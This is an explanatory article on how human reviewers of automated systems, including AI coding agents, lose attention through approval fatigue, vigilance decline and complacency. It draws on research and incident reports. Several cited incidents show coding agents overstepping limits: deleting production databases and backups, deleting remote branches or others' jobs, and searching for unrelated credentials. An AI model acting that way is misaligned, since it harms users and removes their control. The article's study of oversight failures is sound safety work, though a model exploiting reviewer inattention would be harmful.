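# Human oversight that fails through attention drift: how reviewers of automated systems stop noticing limits and warnings

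## What human reviewers of automated systems are asked to notice

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, here called the reviewer, supervises the system and can step in when something goes wrong. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room operators oversee chemical plants, and radiologists oversee software that reads scans. Software developers now oversee AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands over many steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of oversight on two activities, monitoring and intervening. Intervening depends on monitoring, because a reviewer who does not notice a problem will not stop it. Oversight can therefore fail while the reviewer is still present and responding.

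A developer spends an afternoon with a coding agent that shows an approval prompt before each command. The developer answers several dozen of these prompts, to run the tests, list a folder, install a package and run the tests again. Then a prompt appears for a command that would delete rows from the production database, which customers use. It has the same layout and button as the others, so the developer may not read it.

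*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of that moment. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Most testers approved the command. The exact figures need some care because the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check.

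### Three jobs and their boundaries

Human oversight includes approving, watching and checking. When approving, the reviewer answers a prompt, and the system waits for the answer before it acts. When watching, the reviewer can interrupt the system as it runs, so silence counts as consent. When checking, the reviewer decides whether to accept work the system has already done.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the duty to authorise consequential actions to work on autonomous weapons, and the duty to prevent unintended harm to aviation. The user of an AI agent has both duties while also trying to get work done. A developer may well do all three jobs within a day: approve commands in the morning, let the agent run in the afternoon while only partly watching it, and come in the next day to find code it finished overnight. *Human oversight of agentic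 systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that oversight also includes earlier work, beginning with configuration and planning.

A reviewer who does one kind of check well can still miss problems that another kind would catch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gives an example from code review, where an agent may run commands or read secrets without leaving any trace in the code change. A developer who checks every finished line could still miss that the agent opened a password file. Approving every command also does not guarantee that the resulting code is correct.

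Each job has its own boundary, which limits either what the system may do or where people can trust it. For someone approving, the boundary is usually the edge of what the user authorised. For someone watching, it is the point where the system can no longer handle the situation and a person has to take over. For someone checking, it is the kind of case the system tends to get wrong. In an example of checking from Gaube and colleagues, software flags suspected bleeding on head scans, and a radiologist has to catch both the bleeds it missed and its false alarms.

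Many boundaries have no alarm or warning label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples, adapted from the company's internal incident log. When a user typed "cancel my job", the agent looked for the closest match by name and tried to delete it, though the job might have been someone else's. Another user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete the remote copies, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A third agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials, which could have been meant for a different task.

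A delete command looks much the same whether or not the user wanted it. In these cases, whether a command crossed a boundary depended on what the user had meant or who owned what it affected, and neither is visible in the command. If an approval prompt appears before harmless and harmful commands alike, the reviewer learns from it only that a command is about to run.

### Attention drift, and what it is not

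Attention drift is a gradual loss of scrutiny in a reviewer who keeps responding. The term is a descriptive label, not an established psychological measure. Drift is hard to see from outside because the reviewer's approvals still appear in the log. When it happens to people answering prompts, it is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they are approving.

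Oversight can fail for many reasons besides inattention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat attention as part of self-control, and their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. Gaube and colleagues place attention under the detection of cues, which they separate from whether the information was available, whether the person interpreted it correctly, and whether the person had the authority and skill to act. Both schemes rightly keep attention separate from knowledge and authority, because the remedies have little in common.

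A rough test for attention drift is whether the same reviewer, when fresh, would have caught the problem with the same screen and the same time to answer. If so, drift is a plausible cause. If not, telling reviewers to concentrate won't help.

Sometimes a reviewer has almost no time to act. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. Even an alert reviewer would have had only that long to see the command, understand it and find the stop key.

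More often, several causes combine. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes losing a course platform's servers and database in February 2026 while Claude Code was cleaning up duplicate resources. The database held two and a half years of student work, which Amazon restored a day later. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists, and the record was on his old computer.

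He was paying attention for at least part of the evening, because he stopped the agent to ask why its list of new resources was suspiciously long. Later he copied the old record across, but he did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current one with it. The agent then announced that it would run "terraform destroy". That seemed logical to him because he believed the command covered only the duplicates, when it actually covered everything.

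He might have noticed the unpacking if he had paid closer attention. That would have helped much less with the final command, which he saw and judged on false information. He had also decided beforehand to let the agent run such commands, which he described as "something that could be delegated".

That last cause, deliberate delegation, is the easiest to confuse with drift. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" and a developer who approves without reading both let commands through unread, but the first chose to do so. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, and also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. Other developers automate a check so that it needs nobody's attention. One developer in *The Work Behind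 Delegation* (2026) preferred a hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point, to written guidance for the agent, because "a hook is code; it fires every time".

Delegation can be a bad decision, as Grigorev's was, but the remedy then is to decide differently. In practice, it can be hard to tell deliberate delegation from attention drift. Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", in which a person checks less and less because nothing has gone wrong. They accept that it could be a failure of self-control or a change in what the person is trying to do.

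### Hits, false alarms and the 97% problem

Measuring whether a reviewer notices problems takes more than counting the reviewer's answers. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people tell a signal from noise. A hit is a real problem that the reviewer flags, a miss is a real problem that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that the reviewer flags.

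Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 harmful and 90 harmless, and three reviewers each go through all of them.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Harmless, approved | Total approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 83 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Reluctant | 5 | 5 | 2 | 88 | 93 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Distracted | 3 | 7 | 9 | 81 | 88 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

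The careful reviewer's hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which had people sort images into hazardous and safe, gives the usual formula:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

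Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z of 50% is 0, Z of 80% is about 0.84 and Z of 10% is about −1.28, so the careful reviewer's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, about 2.1. Someone who flags at random has equal rates and a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging anything. It is minus half the sum of the two Z values, and a higher c means fewer flags.

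*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, explains why the two numbers need separating. A single accuracy score can change because the overseer has become better at telling harmful from harmless or because it has become more suspicious, and these call for opposite responses. The table can mislead in the same way. The reluctant reviewer can tell harmful from harmless almost as well as the careful one, and could catch more by objecting more readily, though with more false alarms. The distracted reviewer mostly cannot tell the difference, so urging that person to object more would produce many refusals, few of them for real problems.

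The distracted reviewer approved 88 actions and the reluctant one approved 93, so anyone who took a low approval rate as a sign of diligence would wrongly conclude that the distracted reviewer was more diligent.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. That may be right, but Anthropic acknowledges in the same article that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If three of every 100 actions were harmful, a reviewer who refused exactly those three would have a 97% approval rate, and so would a reviewer who approved them and refused three safe actions instead. To judge how well people review, someone therefore has to establish which actions were harmful.

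Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can say no. This is suggestive, but a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command, so the gap in rejection rates could be due to the plans as much as the users.

The swapped-prompt experiment is better evidence than either percentage because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous, so they could measure a hit rate. But d′ is still unknown, since the article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, and a person who refused every command would have had a hit rate of 100%. Individual reviewers are also hard to judge when problems are rare. With three harmful actions in 100, a hit rate can take only four values, and at 0% or 100% d′ can't be calculated because Z is infinite. Researchers then substitute slightly less extreme rates, which makes the calculation possible but adds no information about the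 reviewer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why people end up with jobs like this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing with process plants and flight decks in mind. Designers who think of the human operator as unreliable automate every task they know how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people badly placed to do either.

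Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" draws on earlier vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can require the operator to keep a log so that they look at the dials regularly, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Approval prompts have the same weakness, since they require a response to make reviewers look, and reviewers can keep responding after they have stopped looking.

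Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator has an impossible task. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

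Failures in taking over have a different cause. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running does. These problems are distinct from attention drift because they can affect an operator who is fully alert.

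Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and the operators it describes sat in front of dials. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", but theirs is a position paper and they describe some of their evidence as early. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the discipline Bainbridge helped to found for treating the variability of human performance as a liability to control, when few of the discipline's own solutions would work without that variability. This criticism applies more to designers who respond by restricting the operator than to Bainbridge, who concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed.

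She recommended practice, in the plant or on a simulator, but saw that it would be hardest to justify for the most successful systems, which rarely need a person but may need the greatest investment in training one. She also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about people who learn a task with an AI agent from the start and may never acquire the expertise needed to correct it.

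## Why rare problems are missed, and missed more often as a watch goes on

The vigilance experiments behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit grew out of wartime British air patrols over the Bay of Biscay. On these long flights, an observer watched a radar screen for the blip of a German submarine. The observers had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press). In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why. He examined the observers' working conditions and then copied them in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

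### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with an even duller task. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes participants watching a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one equal step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, which they had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. Either way, at most one movement in 100 was a target.

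Some people watched for one hour and some for two. Detection fell by about 10 percent over the first 30 minutes, then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the early drop drastic, which seems strong for 10 percent, though a drop of that size would matter to a convoy. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in detection of occasional targets as time on watch increases.

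Most of the decline in detection happens early in a watch. National Academies Press reports that across many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Detection may decline even faster among lifeguards. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) cites research in which even highly trained lifeguards became significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes. A break scheduled after two hours is therefore far too late to prevent the decline.

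Mackworth tried several ways of stopping the decline. People who watched for 30 minutes, rested for 30 and then watched again recovered completely. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

That last finding needs a qualification. In one of Mackworth's conditions, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the message made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came. Klein and Feltmate count the call as an interruption, while Shalev counts it as motivation. It was both, so the result can't show which one improved detection. In another condition, Mackworth told participants to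 expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone", which it did after an hour. This warning made no difference.

Interruptions probably help by themselves. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, H. M. Jenkins paused the watch for 30 seconds every five minutes, and detection fell much less than without the pauses.

### Three ways to catch less

A falling hit rate does not reveal its own cause. The reviewer may have become more reluctant to flag things, may have become worse at telling problems from harmless cases, or may have stopped looking for part of the time. Signal detection theory gives the hit rate and false-alarm rate to expect from any sensitivity and criterion:

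hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ reverses the Z function, so it turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. A reviewer who starts the watch with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%.

If the reviewer becomes more reluctant and c rises to 0.5, hits fall to Φ(0.5), or 69%, and false alarms fall to Φ(−1.5), or about 7%. The reviewer can still tell the two kinds of case apart just as well as before.

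Suppose d′ falls to 1.5 instead. If c stays at 0, hits fall to 77% but false alarms rise to 23%. In real watches, false alarms usually fall along with hits, so a loss of sensitivity alone rarely explains the whole pattern. It can still do a lot of harm when combined with reluctance. With a d′ of 1.5 and false alarms still at 7%, the hit rate is only 50%, compared with 69% for the reviewer who was merely reluctant.

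Finally, suppose the reviewer is as sharp and as willing to flag problems as ever but isn't looking 20% of the time. The reviewer flags nothing during that time, so both rates fall by a fifth, to 67% and 13%.

| What has changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ calculated from the rates | c calculated from the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of watch) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| More reluctant to flag | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
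| Less able to tell, false alarms held at 7% | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Not looking 20% of the time | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 |

In the bottom row, a researcher who knew only the two rates would conclude that the reviewer had become both less sensitive and more reluctant, though neither had happened. Klein and Feltmate trace this possibility back to a 1963 paper by Jerison and Pickett, who stressed the observer's decision about whether to attend to the display at all.

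### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers have disagreed about the main cause since they first applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people on watch adopt a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that d′ falls. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, had reviewed several dozen experiments and sided mostly with Broadbent and Gregory. He found that the criterion consistently became stricter with time, and that significant drops in d′ were uncommon and amounted to about 20%.

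In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile the results. In his analysis, sensitivity fell only when cases came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as when listening for a slightly louder tone in a stream of 30 a minute. But in a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found that sensitivity dropped in the vast majority, including many with tasks outside Parasuraman's category.

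Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that finding in 2016. Their argument concerns how researchers handle false alarms, which are scarce in short, easy experiments. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 4 and a c of 1 catches 84% of problems and wrongly flags about one harmless case in 740. If c later rises to 1.5, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to about one in 4,300. A researcher who shows this reviewer 100 harmless cases each time will probably see no false alarms in either set. The researcher then calculates d′ by replacing each zero with a small figure such as 0.5%. The calculated d′ falls from 3.6 to 3.1, although the true d′ is still 4.

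The researchers supported the argument with an experiment in which people watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, the researchers replaced some of the objects with lures, creatures without four legs, to tempt people into false alarms. When they analysed all the responses together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only the targets and the lures, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

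Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017, objecting to the theory, methods and procedure. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and point out that the title of the 2016 paper limits its claim to "modern" vigilance tasks. In older work, Mackworth and Taylor's participants made many false alarms in most conditions, and d′ still fell, so a shortage of false alarms is a poor explanation of their result.

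A newer method hasn't settled the matter. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal and fitted curves to people's responses early and late in the watch. An attentive person should almost never miss an obvious signal, so such misses suggest that the person wasn't looking. McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three causes, namely a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a much larger set of data, the results favoured lapses over a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues therefore describe the stricter criterion and lapses as the robust findings, though two of them also worked on that reanalysis.

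Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity could be artefacts but that rejecting all of them is unwarranted. That seems right. The stricter criterion has the best support, and a good case can be made for lapses. A real loss of sensitivity is most plausible for fast work that relies on memory. The same artefact could arise at work, because reviewers who approve almost everything produce few false alarms. An employer who calculated d′ from their refusals could easily mistake a growing reluctance to refuse for failing ability.

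### Overload, underload and wandering minds

There are several theories of why people miss more problems as a watch goes on. According to overload theories, watching is stressful and demanding, and gradually uses up a limited mental resource. Underload theories attribute the decline to monotony, which lowers people's arousal and lets their attention drift from the task. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) adds an opportunity-cost account, in which people shift their effort to whatever seems more worth doing.

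Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a theory of mind wandering a year before their paper on sensitivity. In this theory, staying on task requires continuous control to keep competing thoughts out, and that control weakens over time. The person still has attention available, but more of it goes to those other thoughts.

None of these theories fully explains the evidence. Sharpe and Tyndall object that a depleted resource doesn't explain why performance drops so early or why it recovers so fast after a brief break. Mackworth's telephone call was such a break, and answering a phone seems unlikely to replenish a resource. Sharpe and Tyndall also doubt that boredom and automatic responding can explain declines in complex, engaging tasks.

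Rann and Almor tried to distinguish between the overload, underload and opportunity-cost theories by having 123 people do a target-detection test and a driving-based tracking task together for about 12 minutes. The decline differed between the two tasks, between measures of the same task, and between fast and slow targets. They concluded that overload, underload and opportunity cost all play a part. That is plausible, but a result that fits all three theories does little to rule any of them out.

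It matters whether a reviewer is overloaded or underloaded, because an overloaded reviewer needs less to do and an underloaded one may need more. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that both conditions impair controllers and that current monitoring systems can't reliably tell them apart. An investigator can't tell them apart afterwards either, because a lapse of vigilance leaves no trace in the logs.

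People may also report fewer targets as a session goes on through no failing of their own, because they start out expecting too many and then adjust. A. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this idea. People at first reported more targets than the experimenters had presented, and the number of reports then fell towards the true number. If they became more reluctant to report targets because they were learning how rare targets were, part of what looks like tiredness is an effect of prevalence, the share of cases that contain a problem.

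### Rare problems

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the images stay in view and they can search for as long as they like. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched simulated baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, or low-prevalence effect.

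Wolfe later explained the effect with two thresholds, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. One is the evidence a searcher needs before calling an item a target, which is the criterion again. The other determines how long the searcher keeps looking before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may also stop sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second part with eye-tracking evidence that searchers look directly at fewer objects when prevalence is low, so they miss some targets without examining them.

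Even experienced people miss more problems when problems are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport security officers among those who show this effect, along with drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These rates don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity. Measuring that requires changing the prevalence while keeping everything else the same.

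### The best criterion for a rare problem

The prevalence effect partly reflects sensible reviewing, because the best criterion depends on how common problems are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a reviewer looks at a case and finds an amount of evidence x that it is a problem. In the standard model, x follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2 for harmless cases and a bell curve of the same width centred on +d′/2 for problems. At any x, the curve for problems is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for harmless cases. If the share of problems is p, the odds that a case is a problem are p/(1 − p) before the reviewer looks and e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) afterwards.

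Flagging is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The best criterion is the value of x at which the two are equal:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false alarm/cost of miss)]/d′

When half of all cases are problems and the two mistakes are equally serious, the logarithm is zero and so is c. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 then catches 84% of the problems. If only 2% of cases are problems, the expression in brackets is 49, its logarithm is about 3.9 and c is about 1.95. The same reviewer, following the best possible policy, catches only 17% of the problems.

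In 1,000 cases that include 20 problems, this reviewer would catch three or four problems and raise one or two false alarms, making about 18 mistakes in total. Flagging nothing would produce 20 mistakes. Keeping c at 0 would catch about 17 problems but raise about 156 false alarms. A reviewer who aims only to make few mistakes therefore does close to the best possible by flagging almost nothing.

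If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, that ratio cancels the ratio of normal cases to problems. The best c returns to 0, and the reviewer should again catch 84% of problems and accept the false alarms that come with that. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is tired or careless. The reviewer may be minimising the number of mistakes when the employer wants to minimise harm, and in that case an instruction to concentrate doesn't address the cause.

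People don't seem to miss as many rare targets as they would if they followed the formula with equal costs. A searcher who misses 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, with no bias either way, has a d′ of about 2.6. At 1% prevalence, that searcher would miss about 70% under the formula's best policy, but only 40% if misses rose fourfold, as they did in Wolfe's experiment. Either searchers already treat misses as the worse mistake or they never fully learn how rare the targets are.

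### Attempts at a cure

The formula also helps explain which remedies have worked. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to slow down and mixing in more common targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only one improved detection of the rare targets. It placed short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback among long stretches with few targets and no feedback.

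Caruso and colleagues explain that the bursts led people to expect more targets, and that they kept expecting more during the stretches where targets were rare. In the formula, this means the searchers were using too high a value of p. Other researchers have raised p by deception. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that they had missed targets on some searches that contained none, and detection improved. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task, people became too ready to report cancer.

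Rewards instead change the consequences of right and wrong answers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find the rare targets, though prevalence had a stronger influence. All of these methods move the criterion, and none should be expected to make people better at telling targets from other things. People who catch more targets this way therefore tend to raise more false alarms too, as happened with the bursts.

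Feedback can also make searchers more likely to miss rare targets. When they learn after every case whether they were right, they get a long run of confirmations that nothing was there and become less willing to report a target. Lyu and colleagues found this in both novices and experts who looked for blast cells, an abnormal kind of blood cell. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting a blast cell shifted significantly when the cells were rare.

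*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the problem may come from mind wandering rather than the criterion. Participants searched online for a coloured T among Ls. Of the 60 left after data cleaning, 33 saw a target on half of the 1,420 searches and 27 on a tenth of them. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

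If that holds up, a reviewer who keeps missing rare problems may need something to hold their attention more than a new estimate of the odds. But the researchers measured mind wandering by asking about it and did not cause it, so something else could have produced both the wandering and the misses. Mind wandering also can't explain why low prevalence made "absent" answers faster, since people took longer to give those answers when their minds were wandering. The faster answers look more like people giving up early. The participants also received no feedback, so there was less to push their criterion up, and mind wandering may have caused a larger share of the misses than it would have with feedback.

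### From laboratory tasks to AI output

A developer who watches an AI agent work is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants. Most of the output scrolling past is harmless, and the developer has to notice the one line that isn't. An agent's output can easily have both of the conditions that, according to National Academies Press, make vigilance worse: a fast stream of background events and irregular timing that gives people no safe moment to rest.

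Approving and checking are different because the prompt or the finished code stays on the screen until the reviewer responds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction in medicine, where screening images remain visible until the expert moves on. This difference seems to matter a great deal. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers of mammograms mostly improved with time on task. It suggests that this is because the images last longer and vary more than those on a radar display, the readers set their own pace, and they may care about finding disease.

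Performance can decline even when the image stays in view. In *Face matching in a long task*, people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Accuracy began just above 80% for both kinds of pair, but it fell close to 50% for pairs of different people, and five-minute rests did not help. The paper suggests that participants had lost the ability to tell faces apart. However, they also answered "same" increasingly often, so a greater readiness to give that answer could account for much of the decline. People checking AI work could likewise miss more problems if "looks fine" becomes their usual answer.

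The prevalence experiments are therefore a better guide to approving and checking than the clock is. Dewis and colleagues came fairly close to everyday review, since their participants used their own computers and clicked through more than a thousand similar screens at their own pace. But those participants knew exactly what they were looking for, whereas someone checking AI-written code has to find an error that nobody has described. This probably lowers d′ and increases misses at any given criterion.

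Other differences could lead reviewers to miss more problems or fewer. Errors in AI output may be much more common than weapons in luggage. At a prevalence of 20%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally and a d′ of 2, the best policy catches 62% of problems instead of 17%. Real review is also more complicated than most laboratory tasks, and National Academies Press describes contradictory results on how complexity affects detection over time. In one experiment with three displays, detection declined from the first signal. In others, people monitoring 6 to 36 sources showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

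A developer usually sees straight away that a harmless command broke nothing, but may discover a subtle flaw weeks after approving it, or never. Until then, the approval looks correct. Reviewers who judge the odds by their own experience will therefore tend to underestimate how common problems are and require stronger evidence before flagging one.

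## Why people watch reliable automation less

People who review a reliable system almost never see it fail. Suppose an accounts clerk has to check software that pays a company's invoices. In the first week, the clerk compares every invoice with its payment, and they all match. Each check takes three minutes and other work is waiting, so the clerk starts checking half of the payments, then only those that look odd. Nothing seems to go wrong, so the clerk gives still more attention to other work. When the software eventually pays the wrong supplier, the clerk is answering emails and doesn't notice.

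A reviewer who pays less attention to an automated system usually suffers no consequences, which encourages the reviewer to pay even less. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) describe much the same loop in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. No single step in it is obviously foolish. A failure can break the loop, but only if the reviewer finds out about it.

Sometimes a single success is enough to make people less careful. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, recounts a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. Track workers had walked back from their work site without incident earlier in the day while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could safely do it again. This case involved no automation, but a developer whose coding agent has been right all week could easily reason the same way.

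### The 1993 experiment

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from two experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In total, 40 people operated a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 people.

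The participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. The third task, which the simulator partly automated, was to watch four meters for faults. A fault shifted a meter's pointer away from its usual centre. Normally the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the shifted pointer and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself ten seconds after it began.

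Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation caught the same number in every block, 14 for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

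Researchers expected people to monitor automation less well when its reliability was constant. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that a person forms a view of a device on first meeting it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. They expected automation whose reliability varied to keep people more open-minded.

In the first ten minutes, the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in how many of the faults missed by the automation they caught. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

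Within the constant-reliability group, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose automation caught 88% of the faults and people whose automation caught 56%. This experiment therefore doesn't quite show that people watch automation less when it is more reliable. Even the less reliable automation, which failed seven times every ten minutes, left people missing many of the failures. These subgroups were small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Participants may also have had little idea how badly they were doing, since a fault they missed soon went away by itself.

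In the other 1993 experiment, participants had only to watch the meters. Parasuraman and colleagues report that participants then detected faults very efficiently, and that varying the automation's reliability no longer made a difference. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other tasks to do.

That separates this problem from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth produced by having people do nothing but watch a clock. The difference in timing helps reconcile the two results. Mackworth's pointer skipped a step and moved on a second later, whereas people had up to ten seconds to notice a faulty meter. A reviewer with one easy thing to watch may do well for some time, then do badly after taking on a second task.

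Good automation also hides how little its reviewer contributes. Suppose the automation catches 87.5% of faults, and one reviewer catches 80% of the rest while another catches 30%. Together with the automation, the first reviewer catches 97.5% of all faults and the second about 91%. An employer who looked only at those totals might not worry much, but if the automation stopped working, the first reviewer would catch 80% of all faults and the second only 30%.

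### More automation and longer waits

Other experiments have varied how much a system does instead of how reliable it is. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four steps, in order: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked a system higher if it did more of a given step or took over a later one. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

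People and machines together generally performed better with more automation while it worked (tau = 0.51). When the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand, they generally performed worse if the system had been more automated (tau = −0.34). People also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing as automation increased (tau = −0.29). The harm seemed most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing the action, as a coding agent does when it picks its own commands.

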